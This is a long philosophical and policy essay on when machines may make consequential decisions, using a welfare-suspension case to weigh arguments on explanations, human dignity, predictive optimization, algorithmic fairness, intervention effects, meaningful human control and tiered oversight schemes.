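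Marta's score of 70% is a borderline case. If it estimates whether she earned more than she declared, her pay slips will settle the matter, much as a biopsy does. If it estimates whether she *hid* income, the pay slips won't be enough, because they can't show whether she under-declared deliberately or by mistake.

Robbins and Moor would both assess a fuzzy decision by its justification, but they disagree about whether a machine can give one. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it used. Modern systems learn patterns that people often can't put into words, and a second program estimates which inputs mattered. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the result.

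Much of Robbins's case would therefore not apply to a machine that disclosed its real considerations. Disclosure may not even need to be so complete, since appeal courts review a judge's written reasons without knowing whether those reasons produced the verdict. Robbins's claim about moral agency would still apply, but it needs a separate defence.

### Choices that no scale can settle

Perhaps the structure of a choice determines whether a human should make it. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) first rejects two simpler tests. High stakes can't be the reason to keep a decision human, because people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. The personal nature of a decision can't be the reason either, because if there were a correct answer about which job was ideal for you, it would be absurd to ignore it merely because the job was yours.

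His own test starts with someone choosing between accountancy, which offers more financial security, and music, which offers more artistic pleasure. Suppose neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should make accountancy the better choice, but often it doesn't. In those cases, neither option is better and they aren't equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par".

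Kozlovski argues that when options are on a par, there is no right answer. A rational person settles the matter by making a commitment, for instance to put security before art, and in doing so shapes who they are. A machine could easily name one of the two jobs, but a person who obeyed it would give up that power. Kozlovski's limit still allows a machine to advise on salaries or working hours. Better reasons from the machine would not remove the limit, because on his account reasons cannot settle the choice.

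They may not really have run out. A person unmoved by the $500 may not know which life would be better for them, but a well-informed adviser might.

Kozlovski extends the argument to companies and whole societies, such as a health service that must choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. The agency makes such a choice when it decides how many families it will wrongly leave without money in order to recover a given sum. But a caseworker handling Marta's file is not deciding the course of their own life, so the argument supports human control of the policy but leaves largely unsettled who should decide individual cases.

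### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who decide about others should be liable to face such decisions themselves, so that the two could in a meaningful sense swap places. Because a machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, they conclude that it should not judge people who can.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who thinks "there but for the grace of god" judges as one citizen among others, so the verdict becomes an act of self-rule.

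This argument applies to decisions by which a democracy governs its members. It fits criminal trials best and plausibly extends to decisions about welfare benefits, since a caseworker could lose their job and need to claim benefits too. It has little bearing on a radiologist reading a scan, because the radiologist does not govern the patient. Under this argument, a judge could still consult a machine, provided the judge makes the decision.

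Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that swapping places is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, the purpose might be to restrain cruelty, because judges who could end up on trial themselves will hesitate to be cruel. A machine with no inclination to cruelty and a firm cap on sentences might do as well. The ideal is also only weakly realized in practice, because a judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to need Marta's benefit.

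*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system, that it comes more easily to people who can imagine themselves in the other person's place, and that it cannot be automated even in principle. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez intend this argument to hold even if machines become superior by every utilitarian measure.

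Mercy usually means sparing someone the rules would penalize, so an agency that programmed its software to forgive every first debt under $500 would only be adding another rule. But if one judge is merciful and the next is not, two similar defendants get different sentences. Sunstein and others hope algorithms will remove this kind of variation, which they call noise. The disagreement is about whether mercy is worth that inconsistency.

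### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka is concerned with what deciders owe, whether or not they could ever change places with the person before them. The argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. It runs in four steps:

1. Judges, doctors and citizens have duties to particular people because of the relationships in which they stand.
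2. When they make a life-changing decision about someone, recognition respect requires an agent who grasps what it means for that person and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving such a decision to the system therefore denies the person respect, even if every human expert would have decided the same way.

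Unlike a responsibility gap, this loss occurs even when nothing goes wrong. Susienka adds that the people who hand over the decision also lose something. An official who has to apply a law to the person in front of them keeps having to ask whether the law is good. If officials and citizens stop doing this, they may come to feel less responsible for their society.

A doctor may still use a machine's prediction if the doctor adopts the conclusion for this patient and takes responsibility for it, rather than merely reporting the output. Susienka also doubts that letting someone override the system would achieve much, because that person would be under pressure to go along with it.

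The objection would still hold if the machine gave better reasons. Susienka quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who says that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". Sparrow means that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. Even if an AI system could bear moral weight, it would still lack the relationship that a judge or doctor has with the person concerned.

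Susienka overstates part of the case in writing that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors and judges also reason from earlier cases to new ones, and a patient would be unwise to ignore a 75% risk. A better argument is that a prediction can leave out facts about Marta that a phone call would reveal. Many human decisions also involve no recognition. A judge who hurries through a crowded list without looking up does not bear the moral weight either, so the argument supports only attentive human decisions.

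The hardest challenge to this case is that keeping decisions human can leave people worse off. In the New York bail simulation, using the model could have meant jailing far fewer people with no increase in crime. Many defendants would surely rather be released by a machine than jailed by a judge who felt the gravity of the decision. Susienka accepts that some people may prefer an AI judge, particularly if they have faced biased treatment, and that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. Susienka therefore concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in some high-stakes settings, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

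The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), found no justification for a general right of this kind and suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better. A system is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Such a right would protect Marta against a misleading score, but it would not give her the recognition Susienka thinks she is owed. Given Huq's argument, defenders of a human decision have to explain why that recognition is worth having when it comes with more mistakes.

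### Machines that decide to kill

Philosophers make a similar argument against letting machines choose whom to kill, whatever military policy permits. They hold that killing a person can be justified only if somebody judges, for moral reasons, that this person may be killed, and that a machine cannot make moral judgements. They conclude that letting a machine select the target fails to respect the victim's dignity, even if a conscientious soldier would have selected the same person.

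Most of the dispute concerns the claim that machines cannot make moral judgements. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), whom Susienka quotes, hold that moral judgement requires a capacity such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, and that robots cannot have these capacities even in principle. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues, about killing in particular, that we know it is wrong partly because we are conscious and understand the gravity of losing consciousness. A computer might store the same moral fact, but its knowledge would be superficial. On this account, a machine that recited excellent reasons would still be unfit to decide, but a conscious machine that could suffer might be fit.

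The argument is about selecting human targets, so it doesn't apply to a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Under this argument, a machine may give a commander information, but a commander who approves a list of names without looking at them has not made the required judgement.

Critics can point out that a landmine does not recognise its victim either. Defenders might reply that mines are wrong for the same reason, or that the person who laid the mine made the judgement. But if laying a mine counts as making the judgement, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can claim to have made it too. The best response is probably that the commander approved a type of target without knowing which people the machine would pick, but artillery crews often don't know whom they will hit either.

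If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, banning it would mean more civilian deaths. Someone who treats dignity as one serious consideration among several would have to weigh it against those deaths and might allow the weapon. Supporting a ban no matter how good the weapon becomes requires the stricter view that no number of lives saved can justify killing by machine.

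### Who may stop Marta's payment

People who want to keep such decisions human would reject the automatic version even if it made fewer mistakes in cases like Marta's. They would say that a caseworker should read her file, decide and be ready to explain the decision to her, because she could lose her home and the agency has duties to her as a claimant.

Robbins and Susienka would disagree about the version in which a caseworker approves the software's proposal. Robbins would object to the proposal to "stop" because it is a recommendation about how the agency ought to treat Marta. Susienka could accept it if the caseworker studied the file and adopted the conclusion as their own, but would expect many caseworkers to click to approve without doing so.

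The flag version, with some changes, comes closest to what they want. The software should report the mismatch and leave out words like "suspicious", unless staff have defined them and can defend the definition. People should also decide how to weigh wrongful stops against wrongful payments in the ranking.

Much of the process could still be automated. The software could match the records, write to all 40,000 households to tell them that two figures differ, and ask for pay slips. It could also close a case when the pay slips explain the difference, because the household loses nothing that would require a human decision. But some households will not answer the letter, and caseworkers can read only a fraction of the files. If the agency can't hire enough people to read the rest, it has to keep paying the households whose files go unread, including those that hid income.

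## The case for asking whether the institution may decide this way at all

Some critics want the agency to show that it may take away a family's income because of a score, and by this procedure, before anyone compares caseworkers with software. Defenders of accuracy and defenders of human judgement disagree about who should decide Marta's case, but both can assume that the agency may suspend payments on that basis.

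*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The decision is arbitrary even if the coach applies the rule to everyone. A runner who was left out would have the same complaint whether software applied the rule more consistently or a person applied it more kindly.

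### Predictive optimization

The most detailed version of this argument concerns one kind of system. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, coined that term for decision-making that meets three conditions: it uses machine learning, it predicts a future outcome, and the institution decides about individuals on the strength of the prediction. They illustrate the boundaries with four ways a college could use software to choose students:

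- The software admits everyone who has a high enough test score and at least one extracurricular activity. It applies a rule that people wrote, with no machine learning.
- A model imitates the past decisions of admissions officers. It copies human judgement and predicts nothing about the applicant's future.
- A model ranks high schools by how well their students will do in college, and the college admits students from the top schools. The prediction isn't about individuals.
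- A model predicts each applicant's first-year grades, and the college admits those with the best predictions. Only this is predictive optimization.

In the last case, nobody at the college writes the admissions rule. Staff choose what to predict, and the model finds whatever rule predicts it best. Wang and colleagues think this explains much of the method's appeal, because the policy then seems to come from patterns in the world rather than from anyone's contestable opinion.

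To find real examples, the researchers went through 387 sources, including New York Times articles about algorithms, papers from a leading machine-learning conference and data-science contests with large prizes. They found 47 potential applications and picked eight that were still in use, well documented and widespread, and that seriously affected people's lives. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, their short account of the project, reports that they then read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms to check against each application.

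### Seven flaws

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Judges may set higher bail for defendants whom a tool rates as likely to reoffend, but higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. Simply reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances.
2. The model often predicts a stand-in for what the institution cares about. Optum's ImpactPro selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients often cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the software understated their needs.
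3. The training data may not match the place where the institution uses the model. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial risk tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to jail too many people.
4. People's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for American courts, had access to 137 facts about each defendant. A simple model with two facts did about as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
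5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants.
6. People can't effectively challenge the result. A glitch in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, produced wrong risk scores. The families didn't know about the errors, so they couldn't ask anyone to correct them.
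7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure. COMPAS includes a questionnaire that asks defendants whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer is safer.

The unequal errors follow from arithmetic. Suppose a tool labels people high or low risk in two groups of 1,000, and in both groups 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. The tool labels 500 people high risk in group A and 200 in group B. In group A, 600 people never reoffend, and 200 of them (33%) were labelled high risk. In group B, 720 never reoffend, and 80 of them (11%) were labelled high risk. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but people who never reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high risk if they are in group A. Equalising those rates would make the label mean different things in the two groups, so somebody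 has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven flaws affect all eight applications, but they marked fewer than half of the 56 combinations as resting on concrete evidence about the particular system. For the rest, including all seven entries for a life-insurance tool called Velogica, they relied on partial evidence, research on similar systems or their own analysis. They attribute these gaps partly to company secrecy, which is a good reason to demand evidence from a company but doesn't prove that its product fails. They also picked prominent, high-stakes systems, so we can't infer from the study how common the flaws are among less consequential ones.

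### Umbrellas and hip replacements

The first flaw is the subject of a long-running dispute. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in 2015 that some policy problems mainly require prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Their main policy example was hip and knee replacement. Patients who die within a year of surgery go through a painful recovery for little benefit, so a health system could predict who will die and give their operations to others.

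Wang and colleagues reply that they know of no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella example. The surgery proposal would avert 10,512 futile operations, but it would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each operation rightly withheld. The model also doesn't estimate how much any patient would gain from a new hip, or take into account whether they would accept the risk.

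That trade could still be worthwhile if the operations went to people who needed them more. But the health system would have to defend it to the patients who waited. Even with a more accurate forecast of deaths, it would still have to decide how much those patients' extra months of pain should count.

### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim, since the public accepted it on the basis of those claims. This is a minimum requirement, not a full theory of legitimacy. If the claims are false, the institution is exceeding the power people entrusted to it. Because the seven flaws undermine the claims and recur across applications, Wang and colleagues say on their project website that people should consider any application "illegitimate by default" until its developer justifies it.

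Under the default, developers bear the burden of proof, but they can still meet it. Wang and colleagues softened the abstract for the 2024 journal version, where they write that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", but they still place that burden on developers.

How much justification an institution owes depends on the application. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements owes very little. An institution owes more when it is a public body, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of granting an opportunity. Stopping Marta's payment meets all four conditions.

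An institution should also consider alternatives. It could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or set simple categories, as American authorities did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Those categories gave older people early access because of their risk, but also rewarded health workers for their service. People could understand the rules, argue about them and roughly predict their own turn. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including doing without the system, would cause other serious harms.

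Their argument targets systems that don't deliver what their developers promise, so it gives little reason to object to one that does. Someone who cares only about accuracy could accept all of it and ask for better tests. To show that an institution may lack the right to use even an excellent predictor, critics need further arguments about reasons and procedures.

### Questions for Marta's agency

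Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, to help people contest or improve particular systems. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), by Amanda Coston and colleagues, likewise proposes questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data are suitable.

Marta's case is on the edge of the definition. Matching her declared wages with the tax filing is a rule that people wrote. The 70% score is closer to predictive optimization if a model learned it from old investigations, because it then predicts what an investigator would find, although the finding concerns something that has already happened. Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition. Adapted to her agency, five questions of the kind the rubric covers would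 be:

1. *Does the score measure what the agency cares about?* The agency wants to find hidden income. Its old files may record "fraud" whenever a household failed to answer a letter, in which case the model has partly learned to find people who don't answer letters.
2. *Do the old files resemble the new ones?* If employers have since changed their payroll software, a pattern that used to indicate hidden wages may now indicate two months' pay in one entry.
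3. *Would another response work better?* A request for pay slips might recover nearly as much money as a suspension without putting anyone's rent at risk.
4. *Can Marta correct a mistake in time?* She would have to learn that her employer's figure caused the suspension, and reach somebody who can restore the payment before the rent is due. The agency should subtract the cost of those staff from the savings it expects.
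5. *Who bears the wrongful stops?* If people with irregular shifts have more mismatches, they will probably lose more payments by mistake. The agency should say how much inequality it accepts, and why.

The agency shouldn't run the automatic version until it has good answers. It needs answers for the flag version too, because the same score determines whose files caseworkers read, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than an unnecessary suspension.

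### Why a fair algorithm isn't enough

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the agency could not satisfy its critics by proving that the software treats all groups equally. If "fair" describes an algorithm's statistics, it tells us little about what happens to people, and if it describes the whole decision-making system, nobody can establish it by examining the algorithm alone.

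Narayanan, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, asks readers to imagine that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. They could still ask whether the state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed, and whether defendants can challenge their scores. Hiring software, similarly, could treat men and women identically and still give employers no good reason to reject anyone. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

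The behaviour of staff matters too. When judges in Kentucky began using risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the scores alone would not have shown this difference between judges.

Narayanan recommends studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation, its staff and software, and the people it decides about. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy often work out their values while choosing between concrete policies, but machine learning requires somebody to state the goal first. If officials don't, the engineers may choose whichever goal is easiest to program, although nobody gave them the authority to set policy.

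The essay is also relevant to the New York bail study, which left open how much crime a society should accept to keep people out of jail. Narayanan cites work by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime justifies it, and that no existing tool can identify the people who pose that risk. Surveys of imagined suffering are a weak basis for a precise threshold, and Narayanan grants that other methods may give different results. But if the finding is even roughly right, courts could adopt the better predictor and still jail many people without sufficient grounds.

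Narayanan adds that companies found complaints about fairness less threatening than demands for reform, and recast those complaints as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". Marta's agency could likewise publish a clean bias audit and call its software responsible without explaining why it should be allowed to stop her payment based on a score.

### Could Marta accept the rule?

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it, a test they base on respect for persons. They apply it to cases such as algorithms that evaluate teachers. The test resembles Estlund's condition for turning expertise into authority.

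The test is whether Marta could reasonably endorse a check, not whether she would vote for it. She may resent every check on her income, but she could reasonably endorse some, because she relies on a scheme that would run out of money if it paid everyone who asked. It is much harder to see how she could endorse losing a month's income to an employer's error she couldn't have prevented, when the agency could have asked her first. That objection would stand even if the software made few mistakes and spread them equally.

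Rubel and colleagues open their book with the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him after receiving a COMPAS report that rated him high risk on three scales. The tool uses a proprietary formula to combine factors such as criminal associates and age at first arrest. Loomis could probably accept that a judge will consider his criminal record, but he would have a stronger objection to a formula he had no way to examine.

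The word "reasonably" is the difficulty, because a taxpayer might say that a reasonable claimant would accept immediate suspension to protect public funds, and the agency will be tempted to agree on the claimants' behalf. One safeguard is a procedure that lets actual claimants object before the rule takes effect.

### Lessons from administrative law

Governments have long delegated power to bodies that know more than their supervisors. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, the law that controls government agencies, for rules about when AI systems may help govern AI. Lawmakers and judges often know less than an agency's experts, and the agency may drift from the purpose lawmakers gave it. People who delegate to an AI system face both problems.

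The first lesson is about when delegation is allowed. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be extremely explicit if the question is of major importance. Caputo suggests that people should similarly delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes.

Some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation to AI at all, or suitable only with close human direction. Caputo suggests critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI as examples. An AI system might still research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

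Other rules keep the agency answerable after it receives its power. It must give its true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones invented afterwards. Courts can check that it gave reasons and considered all the evidence in the record, even if they can't judge whether its expert conclusion was right. Before making a rule, it must usually announce its plan and consider comments from the people affected.

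Caputo presents these as preliminary lessons for AI governance, but they fit Marta's case well. Her agency would need a law that lets it suspend payments before an investigation, and a principle such as "prevent overpayment without leaving families unable to pay rent". It would publish the proposed cut-off and invite comments. A claimants' group or a payroll clerk might then point out that some employers enter two months' wages as one, which could save hundreds of families from suspension. The letter to Marta would have to name the mismatch that triggered the decision, because she could not respond to "your score was too high".

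Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems will eventually reveal more about the systems' reasons than courts can learn about an official's. That would require the reasons a system displays to be the ones that produced its output. Public comment also has limits. Agencies can collect thousands of comments and change nothing, and families in financial trouble rarely have time to write them.

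### Officials predict too

The strongest reply is that officials already make predictions, and face less scrutiny than software does. A caseworker who suspends a payment after a glance at the file has also guessed whether Marta is hiding something. Nobody knows the caseworker's error rate or can inspect the reasoning. Presuming that software is illegitimate until somebody justifies it leaves in place a human practice that may never have been justified either.

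Simple rules have this problem too. Wang and colleagues cite the sociologists Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that welfare rules often have vague goals, that officials rarely test whether the rules work, and that organised interest groups can get their favoured categories added. Algorithms at least leave records that outsiders can analyse, which is how journalists found the disparity in COMPAS.

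Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that machine learning usually replaces a bureaucracy, not one person deciding alone. Bureaucracies developed written reasons, reviews and appeals because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to understand. So the fact that humans are black boxes too is a reason to keep those protections when software takes over.

This answers the claim that software deserves an exemption, but it doesn't show that software should meet a stricter standard than officials. Many real bureaucracies fall well short of the ideal. It seems, then, that the agency must justify any procedure that takes away a family's income, including the one it uses now. It may need more evidence before it starts using software, because software's errors are uniform, but the age of its existing practice doesn't justify keeping it.

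### Evaluating the intervention

Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that an institution that introduces a predictive system is changing its policy, and should evaluate the change by what happens to people. The evaluation should include a comparison with what the institution would do without the system, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", following Johnson and Zhang.

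Their framework separates the facts about a person (*X*), the decision (*D*) and the outcome (*Y*). *Y*(1) is the outcome if the institution intervenes, and *Y*(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. A typical risk score helps the institution choose people by

E[*Y*(0) | *X*],

the outcome it expects for someone like them if it does nothing. To achieve the most with its intervention, it should instead choose them by

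E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*],

the difference it expects the intervention to make.

Suppose the welfare agency can phone one more household to prevent a wrong payment next month. Household A has an 80% chance of a wrong payment, and a call would lower it to 75%. Household B has a 40% chance, and a call would lower it to 10%. The risk score ranks A first, but calling B would reduce the chance of a wrong payment six times as much. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, 2024) reports that predicting an outcome is seldom enough to choose the right intervention. Jon Kleinberg, who helped develop the umbrella example, co-wrote the paper.

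Results from education and employment services show why the institution has to measure outcomes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study found that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had weak or no effects. In an employment pilot, researchers gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so better predictions could have done little to help their jobseekers.

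The method has drawbacks. The agency can't observe what would have happened to Marta under the decision it didn't make, so it needs a randomised trial or strong assumptions about its old records. Outcomes such as eviction may take months to appear. Choosing people by expected benefit can also mean passing over those in the greatest need. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to put need first, but ask it to make that choice openly.

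The agency could still run a useful trial. Where a mismatch would normally lead it to suspend payments, it could keep paying some randomly chosen households while it asks for pay slips. It would then compare the money recovered, the rent arrears and the successful appeals between the two groups. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues that predictions like these, of what would happen under different decisions, can serve as public reasons. Claimants and officials can debate whether recovering an extra $200 per household is worth one more eviction in every hundred, which they can't do with only a score of 70%. If the officials think it is, they still need a law that allows them to make that trade.

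## The case for letting AI decide under human control and responsibility

If the law does let Marta's agency suspend payments on these terms, most current frameworks for AI would allow software to make many of the decisions, provided that people can steer it and somebody answers for the result. People who hold this view would leave many decisions to a capable machine, but they don't think accuracy is enough, because even a very accurate system sometimes does harm, and the people it harms need someone to turn to.

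### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

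*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a human resources executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant called April because his company's software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women. Herbert can't see how it reaches its recommendations, and because it is accredited, he has good reason to think it is fair. It would be harsh to blame him for discrimination he couldn't have noticed. He can't explain to April why she was rejected, because he can only pass on the software's verdict, and the rejection doesn't show that he is prejudiced. If he had ranked the candidates himself, April could have demanded an explanation from him and judged him by it.

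Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, since one can often find someone earlier in the process who was careless. April still has a practical problem, because the developer, the accrediting body and the employer can each blame one of the others.

### Tracking and tracing

The usual remedy is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Control has to be "meaningful" because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on technically controls the weapon but exercises no judgement.

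Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave a philosophical definition of meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a neighbour lying hurt in the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to go out. Their decision-making doesn't respond to the reason they recognise. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and so derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

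The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies might get every picture right only because the wolves in its pictures stand in snow and the huskies don't. It would label a husky in snow a wolf, so it wouldn't be tracking the difference its users care about.

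The same test works on Marta's file. The agency's reason for stopping a payment is that the household earned more than it declared. Staff could take a file for which the software would stop payment, change only the cause of the mismatch, so that the employer has entered two months' pay as one month's, and run the file again. If the software still stops the payment, it is responding to the size of the figure, much as the other program responded to the snow.

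The relevant reasons don't have to be those of the person using the system. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. Engineers can help a system meet the condition by simplifying its surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who was incapable at the moment of the crash is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Modern aircraft have systems that steer away from a collision before a pilot could judge the danger, but the pilot can still check beforehand that the system works and can be overruled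 when necessary. Responsibility for a crash may trace back to the pilot's failure to make that check or, if the pilot did everything properly, to an engineer or inspector.

Tracing fails when the people who have the necessary knowledge are not the people who feel responsible. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this role, but they have had little training and overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

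Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on such approval, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They did think the weapons of 2018 were unfit to start attacks unsupervised on a changing battlefield. They also accept that meaningful human control does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions. Similarly, a welfare agency could have perfect control over its software and use it to drive away people who are entitled to benefits.

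### Sorting decisions into tiers

A manager who accepts all this still has to decide how much a particular system may do alone. Frameworks usually answer by sorting decisions according to some mix of four properties:

- stakes, or how much harm a wrong decision would do;
- reversibility, or how easily people could undo it;
- verifiability, or how cheaply someone could check it;
- speed, or whether a person could step in before it was too late.

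In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) combine two scores to rate risk on five levels. "Model influence" is the weight that the system's output carries compared with other evidence. "Decision consequence" covers how severe and how likely the harm from an error would be, and whether anyone would notice in time. Each score is low, medium or high. Two matching scores give that same level of risk. High and medium give medium-high, medium and low give low-medium, and high and low give medium.

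At the highest level, a human is "in command" and makes the decision, while the system only supports it. At the middle level, a human is "in the loop" and approves each output before anything happens. At the lowest level, a human is "on the loop", watching a system that runs by itself and stepping in when something looks wrong. Software for bank loan decisions has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer stays in command. Software that predicts which students may drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so a teacher or counsellor reviews each prediction. Appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only monitor it.

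The scheme is easy to use but less exact than it looks. Kandikatla and Radeljić put credit decisions in the middle tier in one passage and in the top tier in their worked example. The first score is also circular. If an agency adds a caseworker who gathers other evidence, the software's influence falls, so the scheme requires less oversight and the agency could justify supervising the software less closely. The agency should score the software as if nobody were checking it, then decide how much checking it needs.

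Liu and Xu use a simpler scale based on risk alone. AI may decide by itself on routine matters such as data entry and basic customer support. For moderate-risk tasks, such as moderating online content, it may propose decisions under human supervision. For high-risk uses, such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it may only assist. They add the useful requirement that human decisions must actually take effect. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis and the system records the objection but carries on with the original result, the decision is not under human control.

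Both schemes handle urgent decisions poorly because they give people a larger role as the stakes rise. Kandikatla and Radeljić want human confirmation or strict human authority for a self-driving car's safety-critical manoeuvres, including avoiding a collision. A car that waits for its passenger to confirm will react too late to avoid the collision. The aircraft example suggests a better arrangement, in which people check the system before the journey and let it act in an emergency.

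### How Intelligent AI Delegation assigns a task

The two 2025 schemes put a whole system or type of use into a tier. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the February 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind, assigns authority task by task and lets it change while the work is under way. It covers people as well as AI agents, on either side of the arrangement. Put in order, the process that Tomašev and colleagues describe looks like this:

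1. **Divide the job.** The delegator splits it until someone can check the result of each piece. "Improve our website" is too vague to check, while "make this page pass these ten tests" is not.
2. **Choose who does each piece.** Agents and people bid for the work. The delegator looks at their credentials and weighs cost, speed, privacy and the risk of failure.
3. **Agree on terms.** A contract sets out what counts as success, how much freedom the agent has and how often it reports. It also protects the party doing the work, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels.
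4. **Grant access.** For routine work an agent can hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work it gets access only for as long as the task lasts, if necessary after a person has approved it.
5. **Monitor.** For a short, minor task the delegator may look only at the result. For a long or critical one it follows the steps as well.
6. **Respond to trouble.** If a reversible piece of work fails, the system can hand it to another agent automatically. If the failure is critical and can't be undone, the agent must stop or call a person.
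7. **Check and pay.** The delegator tests the result, asks an outside auditor, relies on a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, or has several agents vote. The payment and a deposit from the agent stay locked up in the meantime. If the delegator disputes the result within a set period, a panel of human experts or AI agents can settle the matter.

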